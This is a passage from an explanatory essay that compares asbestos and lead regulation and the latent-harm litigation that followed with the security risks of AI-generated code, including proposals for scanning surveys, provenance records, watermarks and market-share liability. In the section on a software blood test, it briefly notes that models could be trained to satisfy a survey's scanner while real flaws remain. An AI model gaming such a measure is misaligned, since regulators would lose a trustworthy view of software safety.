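### Why the court struck down the ban

Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of EPA's asbestos ban. In the court's opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Jerry Smith accepted that asbestos is toxic but objected to how EPA had justified the ban (Smith, 1991).

At the time, TSCA required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would reduce the risk enough. EPA had compared the effects of no further regulation with those of ending asbestos manufacturing. The court held that EPA should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and worked out the costs and benefits of each step before reaching a ban.

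The court also objected to the price of some of the bans. EPA estimated that the whole rule would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450–800 million, or roughly $2–5 million per life. Nearly three quarters of the expected deaths came from brakes and similar products. For several other products, the cost per life was far higher:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
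| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

These figures leave out most of the delayed harm that a ban prevents, because they cover only 13 years and mesothelioma appears on average about 35 years after exposure. EPA counted only lives saved up to the year 2000 and treated later ones as "unquantified benefits". Smith pointed out that a twenty-year-old starting work at the time would still be at risk more than thirty years after the calculation ended.

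A longer window would have added lives to the total, but the court also wanted EPA to discount from the date of injury instead of the date of exposure, which would have given each one less weight. Economists usually discount later benefits. At 3% a year, a life saved 35 years from now counts as about 0.36 of a life, and at 7% as about 0.09. Anyone who proposes a limit on a latent harm faces this problem, because the costs begin at once and the benefits come decades later.

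The court's last main objection was that EPA had declined to assess the substitutes for asbestos. Some were known carcinogens, and a study EPA had commissioned questioned whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe in older cars. Smith wrote that a death counts the same whether asbestos or its replacement causes it.

Rothschild, drawing on EPA's archives, disputes the conclusion of many environmental groups and members of Congress that TSCA's cost-benefit test had made a ban impossible. She argues that EPA could have justified the ban with information it already had. EPA had refused to put numbers on many of the benefits and had spent years fighting the White House budget office over whether asbestos was OSHA's job. The opinion supports her on brakes, where the court wrote that it would have been tempted to uphold EPA if the dispute had been only about the figures. It is less clear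 that better numbers would have saved the bans on pipe and shingles, since EPA would still have had to assess the substitutes and milder rules.

According to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, the ruling left in place a ban on new uses of asbestos and on a few existing products, such as flooring felt and specialty paper. A limit is easier to defend before an industry depends on the material. EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under this power until Congress changed the law in 2016.

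### The 2024 ban and the November 2026 ruling

The 2016 amendments required EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. In exchange, Republicans got wider federal power to override state chemical laws, which numbered more than 1,100 by the 2010s. Rothschild thinks Democrats made a bad trade, because the amendments didn't solve EPA's trouble with measuring harm.

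EPA used the new law in March 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported. Little was left to ban by then. American consumption of raw asbestos was below 0.1% of its peak, according to EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), and the only known industrial users were eight plants that make chlorine and caustic soda. Converting them would take $2.8–3.4 billion, though EPA expected most of that investment to happen eventually without a rule. EPA valued the avoided cancers at about $6,000 a year, which excludes several uses, diseases other than cancer, and cleaner air from lower electricity use.

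The phase-out is also slow. According to EPA's *Biden-Harris Administration finalizes ban on ongoing uses of asbestos* (2024), a company converting three plants to the most complex alternative has up to twelve years to finish the last one. The ban does not cover asbestos already installed in buildings. EPA evaluated this "legacy" asbestos separately because a court ruled in 2019 that the agency could not leave it out of its review.

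On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the asbestos ban without deciding whether the ban was lawful. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, explains that the judges themselves had raised the question of standing a few days before the hearing. To have standing, a challenger must show that the rule causes it an injury the court could remedy. The chemical industry's trade associations wrote almost nothing about standing in their opening brief. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, a post by a workers' compensation lawyer, reports that Olin, the only directly regulated company in the case, had withdrawn in May.

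Unions and health groups, which wanted a stricter rule, lost too. A firefighters' union cited data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the rate of the general population, but the court called its claim of increased risk vague conjecture. This reasoning makes it hard to prevent a latent harm through the courts, because exposed people may be unable to show an injury until they fall ill, when a stricter limit is too late to help them. A company can show the cost of a limit immediately, and the trade associations could probably have met the court's test by naming an affected member.

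### The methylene chloride ruling

Two months earlier, the same court had struck down a similar rule on its merits, EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride. This solvent is used in paint strippers, and its fumes have killed workers. The rule banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and limited exposure in the rest to 2 parts per million over eight hours, compared with OSHA's limit of 25 (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). On 15 September 2026, the court vacated both the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*).

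The two main faults Jones describes are that EPA made one finding for the whole chemical instead of one for each use, and that it assumed without enough evidence that workers wear no protective equipment. According to the Environmental Law Institute (ELI), the agency had already stopped defending both positions after the change of administration. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson, Engler and Schmit (2026) expect the ruling to affect other chemical rules because it requires EPA to have strong evidence on record and good reasons for dismissing contrary evidence.

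The asbestos ban is somewhat better protected. EPA based it on findings for particular uses, so the first fault would be harder to allege, and TSCA normally allows only 60 days for a challenge. But a future administration could reopen the rule, as EPA tried to do in 2025 before dropping the effort that July. Bloomberg Law's *Unions Drop Lawsuit Over Solvent Rule to Focus on EPA’s Revision* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the agency was revising three other chemical rules from the same period while courts considered challenges to them.

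### Lead in paint and petrol

In 1904 a doctor in Brisbane, J. Lockhart Gibson, traced lead poisoning in children to the paint on verandas and railings. A 1921 international convention restricted white lead in interior paint, but the United States never joined it. American paint makers kept promoting lead paint, some of them with colouring books for children. The federal government didn't effectively ban lead paint for homes until 1978, when it limited lead to 0.06% of paint by weight. By then titanium dioxide had replaced lead in most interior paint, so this ban, like the one on asbestos, came after most of the material was in place.

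In October 1924 five workers died after making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Several had violent hallucinations before they died. The US Surgeon General called a conference, where the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhaust would build up slowly, before the public noticed. The committee that followed found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research at public expense.

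The government did not fund that research. For about four decades most of it came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory received money from the additive's makers. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm below a threshold, and that critics had to prove otherwise. One of his comparison groups, Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, was also exposed to lead because they ate from lead-glazed pottery. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe's work was largely public, unlike the asbestos companies' secret mouse results, but hardly anyone without a financial interest was doing the same research.

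### Why the petrol phase-out worked

The phase-out of leaded petrol began partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers started fitting in 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants. New cars therefore needed unleaded petrol. The EPA also limited lead in petrol on health grounds. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld those limits, ruling that the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act on a significant risk before anyone had proved harm.

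Blood tests then showed the effect within a few years. The second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II) tested blood from nearly 10,000 Americans between 1976 and 1980. Average blood lead fell by about 37% in that time, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. In 1982 the EPA was considering weaker limits, but this evidence helped persuade it to tighten them. In 1985 it ordered refiners to cut lead from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 by the following January. The next survey, in 1988–1991, found an average of 2.8, down 78% from 12.8 for 1976–1980 as a whole. Food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans during this period, so petrol does not explain the whole decline.

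Three features of leaded petrol made this possible. Refiners could raise octane by other means at modest cost. Only a handful of companies made the additive and a few hundred refineries used it, so EPA could check them all. Blood lead has a half-life of about a month, so a survey could show whether a limit was working long before the children surveyed grew up.

Asbestos, like lead, had substitutes for many uses, but it had no equivalent of the blood test for lead. Asbestos disease takes decades to appear, and no routine test shows how much asbestos a whole population inhaled last year. If someone can measure exposure, feedback can come quickly even when the harm is slow to appear. EPA could see from blood tests that less lead was reaching people's blood, without forecasting how many IQ points a limit would eventually save.

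### Warnings about AI-generated code

Outsiders published warnings about AI-generated code almost from the start. GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, and about two months later Pearce and colleagues published a test of its security. Anyone who can use a model can test its code in an afternoon, without access to company archives, whereas asbestos workers' illnesses took decades to become visible.

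Research funding also differs. Asbestos and lead companies paid for studies and benefited when those studies found no harm. Much of the research on insecure AI code comes from companies such as Veracode and Checkmarx, which sell tools for finding insecure code and benefit when studies find a lot of it. The published tests are therefore at greater risk of exaggerating the problem than of hiding it.

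The companies that run AI coding assistants can record how much code their models write, which suggestions users accept, and often what kind of program the code is for. With customers' permission, they could also scan that code for flaws. Outside researchers can't see these records, so they have had to rely on voluntary labels on AI-generated code or on inaccurate detectors. There is no public evidence that AI developers have hidden findings about insecure code. This is only mildly reassuring, because Simpson's letters about asbestos stayed private for about forty years, and AI coding assistants are about five years old.

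Developers have acted on some of the warnings. Models now usually avoid SQL injection, but they still fail most of Veracode's log injection tasks, despite the company's repeated reports of the problem. Governments have also begun to act. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for products with digital elements. So far the fourth condition holds only partly for AI-generated code, and it could stop holding if developers responded to the remaining warnings.

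### A blood test for software

A software equivalent of the blood lead test would have to measure flaws in programs that people use, and respond within months when developers change their tools. No existing measure does both. CVE counts rise when people search harder for flaws, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that software has more of them. Veracode's scores come from set coding tasks, so they do not show how much insecure code goes into use.

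The closest equivalent would be a regular scan of a random sample of programs in use. Each scan would use the same tools and record the share of programs with a serious flaw, the age of the flaws, and, where known, whether a model wrote the code. Inspectors could also plant known flaws in copies of some programs to measure what share the scanners miss.

If 12% of programs had a serious flaw and better tools reduced this to 9%, a survey would need about 1,600 programs in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. NHANES II tested about six times as many people. Access is a bigger problem than sample size, because much of the software that matters most is private and its owners would want a guarantee of confidentiality.

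A scan would also be easier to fool than a blood test. If developers trained models to satisfy the survey's scanner, the measured rate could fall while flaws in the programs' logic remained. Changing the tools would reduce this problem but make survey rounds harder to compare, so the survey would need to run the old and new tools together for a while. A flaw count is a cruder measure of danger than blood lead, since one flaw in a hospital's records system can matter more than a thousand in programs that never go online.

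### Who should have to prove what

Much of what happened with asbestos and lead depended on who had the burden of proof. Kehoe put it on critics who had no research money. Under TSCA, EPA had the burden for chemicals already in use, and it took ten years to produce a rule that the court rejected. For new medicines, American law requires the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

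For AI-generated code, splitting the burden of proof between developers and the regulator would work better than placing it all on either one. Developers would supply usage data and test results, which they can provide far more easily than outsiders can reconstruct them. The regulator would have to justify any limit, and could not impose a ban merely because evidence was missing. If the regulator had to prove harm first, it would depend on data that developers hold. Proving safety before release may be impossible for developers, because the same model can write a harmless game or a payment system.

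Regulation can also be too slow to keep up with AI coding tools. EPA finished its risk evaluation of chrysotile in December 2020 and issued the ban in 2024, and the court case ended in November 2026. Over a similar period, AI coding tools went from completing lines to carrying out whole tasks. A limit on a named model, or one based on Copilot's 40% failure rate in 2021, would have been obsolete before a court ruled on it. The petrol limit was more durable because it set a maximum amount of lead per gallon and let refiners decide how to meet it. A comparable rule for software would set a security standard for certain kinds of program, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

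### The case against early limits

The strongest objection to limiting AI-generated code is that a limit helps only if the substitute is safer. The Fifth Circuit raised the same objection about asbestos brakes. Without a good baseline for human-written code, nobody can say whether it is safer than AI-generated code.

Limits could also reduce the number of repairs. In the earlier illustration, AI tools raised the stock of flaws to 6,000. Suppose a limit on AI brings new flaws back to 1,000 a year but also deprives owners of tools that find and fix them, and the yearly removal rate drops from 25% to 15%. The stock then settles at about 6,700, which is higher than without the limit. These numbers are invented, but the concern is realistic, since projects such as Anthropic's Glasswing already use AI to find serious flaws. Limiting the use of AI to write code, while still allowing its use to find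 flaws, would avoid much of this problem.

The other lost benefits are harder to count. Cheaper programming gives a small charity software it could not otherwise afford, and a ban would take this away even when the program holds nothing worth stealing. A ban would also encourage programmers to hide their use of AI by removing the labels that researchers rely on, which would make flaws harder to trace later.

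Rapid improvement in AI models is a reason to wait before imposing broad limits, because next year's models may avoid today's mistakes. But better models don't help with code already in use unless someone uses them to repair it. Waiting is therefore riskier where one break-in cannot be undone, as with stolen medical records, than where owners can fix a flaw later with little damage.

Narrow limits make the most sense in the second group. A hospital could require a threat model and an independent security review for any new code that handles patient records. In Kabanov's tests, these steps prevented only some of the flaws and took much more computing. But the hospital would need the extra computing for only a small part of its software, and it could drop the requirement if later models made it unnecessary.

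## Tracing a late harm to its source

When limits fail or come too late, victims who want compensation usually have to show whose product harmed them. The fifth condition, lost traces, is met if this is hard to show by the time the damage appears. Asbestos and lead meet the condition, but code meets it only partly because version histories preserve much of the evidence. They often don't record whether AI was used, however.

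### What a victim ordinarily has to prove

A claimant must normally show that the harm would probably (with a chance above 50%) not have happened without the defendant's wrongful act. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips points out that this test makes some defendants pay for harm they did not cause and lets others avoid paying for harm they did. Accidents seldom raise this problem, since a person injured by a broken ladder, for example, still has the ladder with the maker's name on it.

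That kind of evidence is lost over time. American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages until 1971, and some of the patients' daughters developed cancer after a latency of at least 10 or 12 years. According to the California Supreme Court's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), about 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula. Pharmacists often dispensed whichever brand they had in stock, and the manufacturers kept no records of who took the drug. By the time the cancers appeared, neither the daughters nor the companies could identify which company had made the pills a particular mother had taken.

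When an illness has several possible causes, statistics can help identify the source, because an exposure that more than doubles a person's risk is more likely than not to be the cause. Enid Costello, who died of mesothelioma in 2006, had worked for 18 years in a factory that exposed her lightly to asbestos. The trial judge found that this raised her risk from 24 in a million, the risk from asbestos in ordinary air, to 28.39 in a million. The chance that the factory's asbestos caused her illness was therefore about 15% (4.39 out of 28.39), and the judge dismissed her daughter's claim.

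### Dividing damages by market share

Judith Sindell, whose mother had taken DES, sued 11 drug companies after developing a bladder tumour. Her lawyers relied on a 1948 case in which two hunters had carelessly fired in the same direction and one had hit a man in the eye. Nobody could tell which hunter had hit him, so the court held both liable unless one could prove he hadn't. The California Supreme Court would not apply that rule unchanged in Sindell's case. Both hunters had been in court, but her appeal involved only five of the 200 companies that had made DES, and perhaps none of the five had made the pills her mother took.

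The court instead used sales. If a claimant sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each pays its own market share of the damages, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born. With invented market shares and damages of $1 million, the division looks like this:

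| Company | Market share | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | $500,000 |
| B | 25% | $250,000 |
| C | 15% | $150,000 |
| Companies not sued | 10% | $0 |

The victim does not recover the last $100,000, because the court confirmed in 1988 that companies need not cover one another's shares. It had ruled in 1985 that suing a single company with 10% of the market was not enough.

If 1,000 women each suffer $1 million of harm and company A made half the pills, it harmed about 500 of them. Paying half of every claim costs it $500 million, the same as paying those 500 women in full. Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company could have to pay a victim it had most likely never harmed. That is true of company C in any single case, but over many cases the errors largely cancel out if most victims sue and every pill is about equally dangerous.

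### Raising the risk of mesothelioma

British courts faced a different gap in the evidence. They knew who had exposed the workers to asbestos but not whose fibres had caused the cancer. Thomas Fox, one of three workers in the House of Lords case *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), insulated pipes for up to two years in the 1950s, work that covered him in dust from head to foot. He then worked at the Liverpool docks until 1989, unloading sacks of asbestos for employers nobody could later identify. Since a single fibre might cause mesothelioma, each employer could argue that the fatal one came from elsewhere.

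The Lords ruled that, in such cases, an employer who carelessly and materially increased a worker's risk counts as having caused the disease. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might pay for a cancer it had not caused, but thought leaving the victim with nothing would be a greater injustice.

In 2006 the Lords limited each employer's payment to its contribution to the risk, measured by the length and intensity of the exposure and perhaps the type of asbestos. If a man had worked two years for a firm that later went bankrupt and six years in an equally dusty job for a solvent one, the solvent firm would pay 75% and he would lose the rest. Parliament reversed this within months through the Compensation Act 2006, which makes the solvent firm liable for the full amount and lets it try to recover part of it from others. This rule matters more the longer a disease takes to appear, because more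 of the employers will have gone out of business. Costello's daughter eventually won under it, even though the factory had raised her mother's risk by only 18%.

The British rule in *Fairchild* applies only when the competing causes harm the victim in the same way. In an earlier case, a premature baby had gone blind, and a hospital's mistake with oxygen was one of five possible causes. The Lords refused to relax the test because the other four worked differently and involved no fault by the hospital.

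### The lead paint suits

Steven Thomas was born in 1990 and lived as a small child in Milwaukee houses built in 1900 and 1905. By July 1993 he had 49 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and he was treated in hospital for five days to remove it. Laboratory tests of the old paint ruled out two of the three main lead pigments, leaving white lead carbonate, but could not show who had made it. He recovered about $324,000 from two landlords' insurers and sued seven pigment companies.

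The trial court found that Thomas's case differed too much from the DES cases. His houses could have been painted at any time over most of a century, while a pregnancy lasts nine months. His learning difficulties could have had other causes, whereas DES caused a rare cancer, and the pigments, unlike DES, had several formulas. In 2005 the Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless let him sue in *Thomas v. Mallett*, under a rule called risk contribution. He had to prove that white lead carbonate had injured him, and that the companies had wrongfully made or marketed it while the houses stood. Each company then had to show that its pigment could not have reached the houses. A victim could sue one company and recover all the damages from it, which California did not allow. If there were several defendants, the jury could divide the damages by market share and by what each company had known, tested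 and warned about.

The ruling removed only the need to identify the maker. Thomas lost in 2007, when a jury found that he had swallowed white lead carbonate but that it had not injured him. Wisconsin's legislature abolished the rule for lead paint in 2011, but a federal appeals court refused to apply the repeal retroactively, according to Hamilton Consulting. Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory* (2021) reports that about 170 suits relied on the rule. Three went to trial in 2019 and produced a $6 million judgment, which the appeals court reversed in 2021.

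States and cities tried to avoid the problem by suing for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. They asked for money to make homes safe, so they did not need to link one company's pigment to one child. Rhode Island sued in 1999. In 2006 a jury found that the "cumulative presence" of lead pigment in the state's buildings was a public nuisance and that three companies were responsible for it, according to the Rhode Island Superior Court's *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* (2007). The clean-up would have cost an estimated $2.4 billion, but the state's supreme court overturned the verdict 4–0 in July 2008 (summarised in Goodwin's *Rhode Island High Court Rejects State's Public Nuisance Claim*, 2008).

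California's case began in 2000 and had the opposite outcome. A trial court ordered Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and ConAgra to pay $1.15 billion towards making homes safe in ten cities and counties. In November 2017 an appeals court upheld most of the ruling but found no adequate proof of causation for homes built after 1950 (Justia, *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co*, 2017). The trial court then cut the sum to about $409 million. In July 2019 the companies settled for $305 million, roughly a quarter of the original order.

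### Why the courts disagreed

The Rhode Island court rejected the state's nuisance claim because the companies no longer controlled the pigment when the harm occurred and the state had not shown interference with a public right, according to PropertyCasualty360's *R.I. Court Rejects Nuisance Claim* (2008). The California court focused on the companies' conduct at the time of sale and held them liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing of the danger to children, as Environmental Defense Fund's *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (2017) explains. It also accepted that the public has a right to housing that does not poison children.

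Courts disagree about who should lose when the evidence is gone. In a 2007 nuisance case brought by St. Louis, Missouri's supreme court required the city to prove whose paint was in which home. In *Sindell*, by contrast, the majority reasoned that companies selling a drug with delayed effects had helped to make proof unavailable. That argument is stronger when companies knew of the delay than when they had no reason to expect it. Suits over AI-generated code would probably divide courts in the same way, because a model's developer does not control the code once a customer has it but may have advertised the model as safe for sensitive work.

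### What a version history can prove

Version histories often give investigators a record of the source, which they lacked with asbestos fibres and lead pigment. They can find the faulty line, use version-control software to identify the commit that last changed it, and compare the program before and after. In one project described by Liu and colleagues, Copilot added a command that could let an attacker run programs on a server if it received a stranger's input. The history shows the file, the line, the commit, and the later commit that removed the danger.

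Tracing is harder when the flaw is an omission, such as a missing check, because there is no faulty line to follow. A team may also have moved the code from another project without its history, or combined fifty commits into one. The name on a commit proves little on its own, since anyone can type any name unless the project requires digital signatures.

Records sometimes show whether AI wrote a line of code. Liu and colleagues found identifiable traces of 29 AI coding tools. In Anthropic's public repository for a C compiler, Claude appears as the top contributor, with 3,957 commits. But a programmer who copies an answer from a chat window and commits it under her own name leaves no trace of the model, and detectors make too many mistakes to be relied on instead.

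### One unsafe query, three years later

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that looks up patients by name, and the model suggests the unsafe query shown earlier. She tries it with "Ada", sees the right record and accepts the code. Her company ships the program to a clinic. Three years later a criminal uses SQL injection to copy 40,000 patients' records.

The criminal is plainly a cause, but police may never identify him, and he may have no money. The others will argue that his crime broke the chain of causation between their mistakes and the harm. Courts often accept this argument when a stranger's deliberate act was hard to foresee. They are less likely to accept it when the missing precaution was meant to prevent exactly that attack. This principle appears in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Programmers use placeholders in queries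 largely to stop this attack, so the company's argument would be weak. It would be much stronger if the criminal had bribed a clerk for a password, because safe code would not have stopped him.

The company's role is fairly easy to prove. It shipped the flaw, and a scan or review that caught the query would have prevented the theft. The programmer also contributed by accepting the code, though employers are usually liable for mistakes employees make at work. If the company had sent the clinic a fix a year before the attack and the clinic never installed it, the clinic contributed too.

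The model's role is harder to judge, even with a perfect record of its suggestion, because the programmer might have written the same flaw herself. Suppose the model writes such queries unsafely 16% of the time, close to the average in Veracode's tests, and she would do so 10% of the time. The chance that she would have avoided the flaw without the model is then about 38% (6 out of 16), too low to meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If her own rate were 5%, the chance would be 69%. Without a good estimate of the human rate, a court couldn't tell whether using the model had made the theft more likely, even if it knew exactly which model wrote the query.

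A patient faces another gap if someone opens a bank account in her name, because the details could have come from the clinic, an insurer or a shop that also lost her data. When several careless organisations have leaked the same details, her position resembles Fox's, and a court could in principle treat each leak as adding to the risk. But British courts have so far kept that exception narrow, and it would not help her if she might have given the details to a fraudster herself.

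Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that opaque models and long chains of suppliers undermine the law's assumption that people can trace causes. This argument applies better to an agent's unexplained decision than to an unsafe query, because people can see how the query let the criminal in without understanding why the model wrote it. For theft through ordinary code, the hardest links to prove are the model's contribution and the patient's loss.

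### Provenance records, component lists and watermarks

A provenance record would help trace the model's contribution. The coding tool could attach a signed note to each commit giving the model, its version, the date and which lines the programmer changed. At one kilobyte per note, a company making 1,000 commits a day would add only about 365 megabytes a year. It would be harder to get every tool to use the same format and to protect confidential prompts. The record would still miss code that programmers paste from tools that do not take part. A company may also prefer not to keep evidence that a claimant could use against it.

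Companies also have to keep the notes for at least as long as the flaws remain in the code. The flaws that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied lasted just over four years on average, with exponentially distributed lifetimes. If other flaws follow the same pattern, about 48% are still in the code after three years and 9% after ten. A company that deleted its notes after three years would then have no record of where the remaining flaws, nearly half of the original number, came from.

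A component list, often called a software bill of materials, names the ready-made components in a program and their versions. Build tools can produce most of it automatically, and it can show within minutes whether a product contains a faulty version of Log4j. But it does not show who wrote a line of code or whether an attacker can reach it. It also omits the query in the clinic's program, because code that a model writes from scratch has no component name or version number. Component lists are therefore almost no help in tracing a mistake that a model has repeated in a thousand separate programs.

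Watermarks put evidence of the code's origin in the code itself. When a model could choose between several equally good words or symbols, a secret key makes it favour some of them, and whoever holds the key can later count the favoured choices. If the key favours half the options, human code with 200 such choices should contain about 100 favoured ones, and fewer than one in 50,000 such files would contain 130 or more by chance. But the unsafe query may contain only ten such choices, mostly names. Even a test that required all ten to be favoured would falsely flag one in 1,024 human-written snippets, or about 1,000 in a scan of a million.

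Adding a watermark takes little computing, but Wang and colleagues point out that it needs the model provider's cooperation. It also cannot cover code that already exists. Users of a downloadable model can switch the watermark off, and a programmer may erase it by renaming variables. A watermark could support other evidence about who wrote a long file, but it would be weak evidence for a passage of only three lines.

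Of the three, a signed provenance record is the most useful for assigning responsibility, and the law could encourage companies to keep one. Tran describes proposals and reforms, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, that ease the claimant's burden of proof, in some cases by presuming a fact unless the defendant disproves it. If a company failed to keep a record it should have kept, courts could presume that its model wrote the faulty code. Deleting the record would then no longer protect the company.

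### Market share when models differ

Liability could be divided by market share when no record survives of whose product caused the harm, but this assumes that each company's product is about equally dangerous. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that this depends on the unit of measurement, because each milligram of DES carried the same risk but the pills came in different doses. The risk per thousand lines of code differs between models, so a fair division would multiply each model's share of the code by its flaw rate when the code was written. The table uses invented figures for three models and a loss of $1 million.

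| Model | Share of code | Unsafe queries | Payment by market share | Payment adjusted for flaw rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 5% | $500,000 | $192,000 |
| B | 30% | 15% | $300,000 | $346,000 |
| C | 20% | 30% | $200,000 | $462,000 |

Dividing liability by market share alone makes the developer of model A, the safest model, pay more than two and a half times what it should, while the developer of model C pays less than half of what it should. It also gives each developer little reason to lower its flaw rate, because much of the saving goes to its competitors.

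Adjusting each developer's market share for its model's flaw rate requires figures that hardly anyone keeps. Flaw rates change with the model's version, the programming language and the wording of the request, and a court hearing the clinic's case would need the rates from three years earlier. A regulator could require developers to save dated test results or preserve old models for later testing. People also write unsafe queries, so if a human might have written the code, the court has to set aside a share for human programmers, whom the victim probably cannot identify. Dividing liability by market share works best when all models make the flaw about equally often, people rarely make it, and the victim can show that a model wrote the code but not which one.

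## Liability and insurance when harm arrives late

Identifying the responsible company does not help a victim if that company has no money. The sixth condition, insolvent payers, is that those who caused the harm can no longer pay when it appears. This is plausible for small companies that sell AI-written programs, but less so for the largest AI developers. Insurance could pay instead, as it did for much asbestos harm, but most current policies for software mistakes would not cover a claim made after the company has closed.

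### How liability is meant to deter

Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm. If a security review costs $300,000 and would save a company $1 million in expected damages, the company should pay for it. If a cheaper precaution works as well, the company can choose that instead, without waiting for a regulator to approve it.

This works only if the company expects to pay. A late claim can fail because a time limit has passed, because the law does not compensate that kind of loss, or because the defendant has no money. The rules about kinds of loss apply to early claims too, but they matter here because they exclude many of the losses that hidden software flaws cause.

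Liability may also discourage companies from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the threat of lawsuits gives AI developers a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood dangers. A test that finds a flaw can become evidence against the company that ran it, as Sumner Simpson's letters about asbestos did. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. This argument is more convincing under a negligence rule, where a company can escape liability by showing it took proper care. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so records of its care protect it less.

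### Companies that cannot pay

A defendant is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full damages a court awards. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose.

Suppose a company worth $2 million sells software to clinics, and a flaw in it could cause $20 million of harm. A $200,000 security review would cut the chance of this from 5% to 1%. The review prevents $800,000 of expected harm (4% of $20 million), four times its cost. But the company can lose only $2 million, so the review saves it just $80,000 in expected payments. If the harm would come ten years later, and the company has an even chance of closing by then, the saving falls to $40,000.

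Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. If the harm comes while the company still exists, the $200,000 review is worthwhile under strict liability only for a company with at least $5 million, because it reduces the risk by 4 percentage points. Under negligence, a company that pays for the review isn't liable, so it avoids the whole 5% risk and needs only $4 million. Under either rule, the review would cost the $2 million company more than it could expect to save.

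Later economists questioned whether poor companies take too little care. One argument was that a company likely to lose everything in an accident may as well spend its money on safety first. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) reply in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* that the company's owners would instead pay themselves the spare money as dividends, so that no victim could claim it.

Companies can also choose to become judgment-proof. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two of its former employees. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that Kepone dust covered the plant's floor and that both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

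Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested whether companies commonly moved dangerous work into separate firms to avoid liability. They argued that hazards with a long delay give companies a strong reason to do this, because the damages are large and there is plenty of time to arrange it. They ran regressions on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability for occupational disease expanded. They linked the change in liability to substantial changes in small-company entry in risky industries, which they took as a sign that companies were splitting off hazardous work. The data cover only the number of small firms, so they do not show directly that any particular firm was founded to avoid claims.

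Alberini and Austin found a similar pattern for pollution. They compared toxic spills across US states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. They found that strict liability made spills less serious, but the effect appeared only after they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that risky work was moving to smaller firms. Strict liability can therefore reduce harm overall even if some companies evade it.

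The AI industry could divide in the same way without anyone planning it. The largest AI developers could pay for many thefts like the one from the clinic, but a two-person company selling a program written by a model probably could not. If the AI developer's terms of service make that company responsible for everything the model produces, the risk falls on the company less able to pay. A large developer could still become insolvent if thousands of programs contained the same mistake and courts held it liable for all of them.

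Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, because a company then pays a premium based on the harm it may cause, whatever its assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that this can make companies less careful if the insurer cannot observe how careful they are. An insurer can easily check whether a software company scans its code, but not whether a programmer read the agent's last change. Shavell also notes that requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of money may exclude some that should be allowed to operate. Our two-person company might be able to afford a premium for a rare $20 million loss, but not to keep $20 million in the bank.

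### Borel and the time limits on claims

Clarence Borel installed insulation in shipyards and refineries along the Texas–Louisiana border from 1936 until 1969. He knew the dust was unpleasant but thought it dissolved in the lungs. In 1969 doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis, and he sued eleven asbestos manufacturers. He died of mesothelioma the next year, before the trial. A jury found in favour of his widow and set the damages at $79,436.

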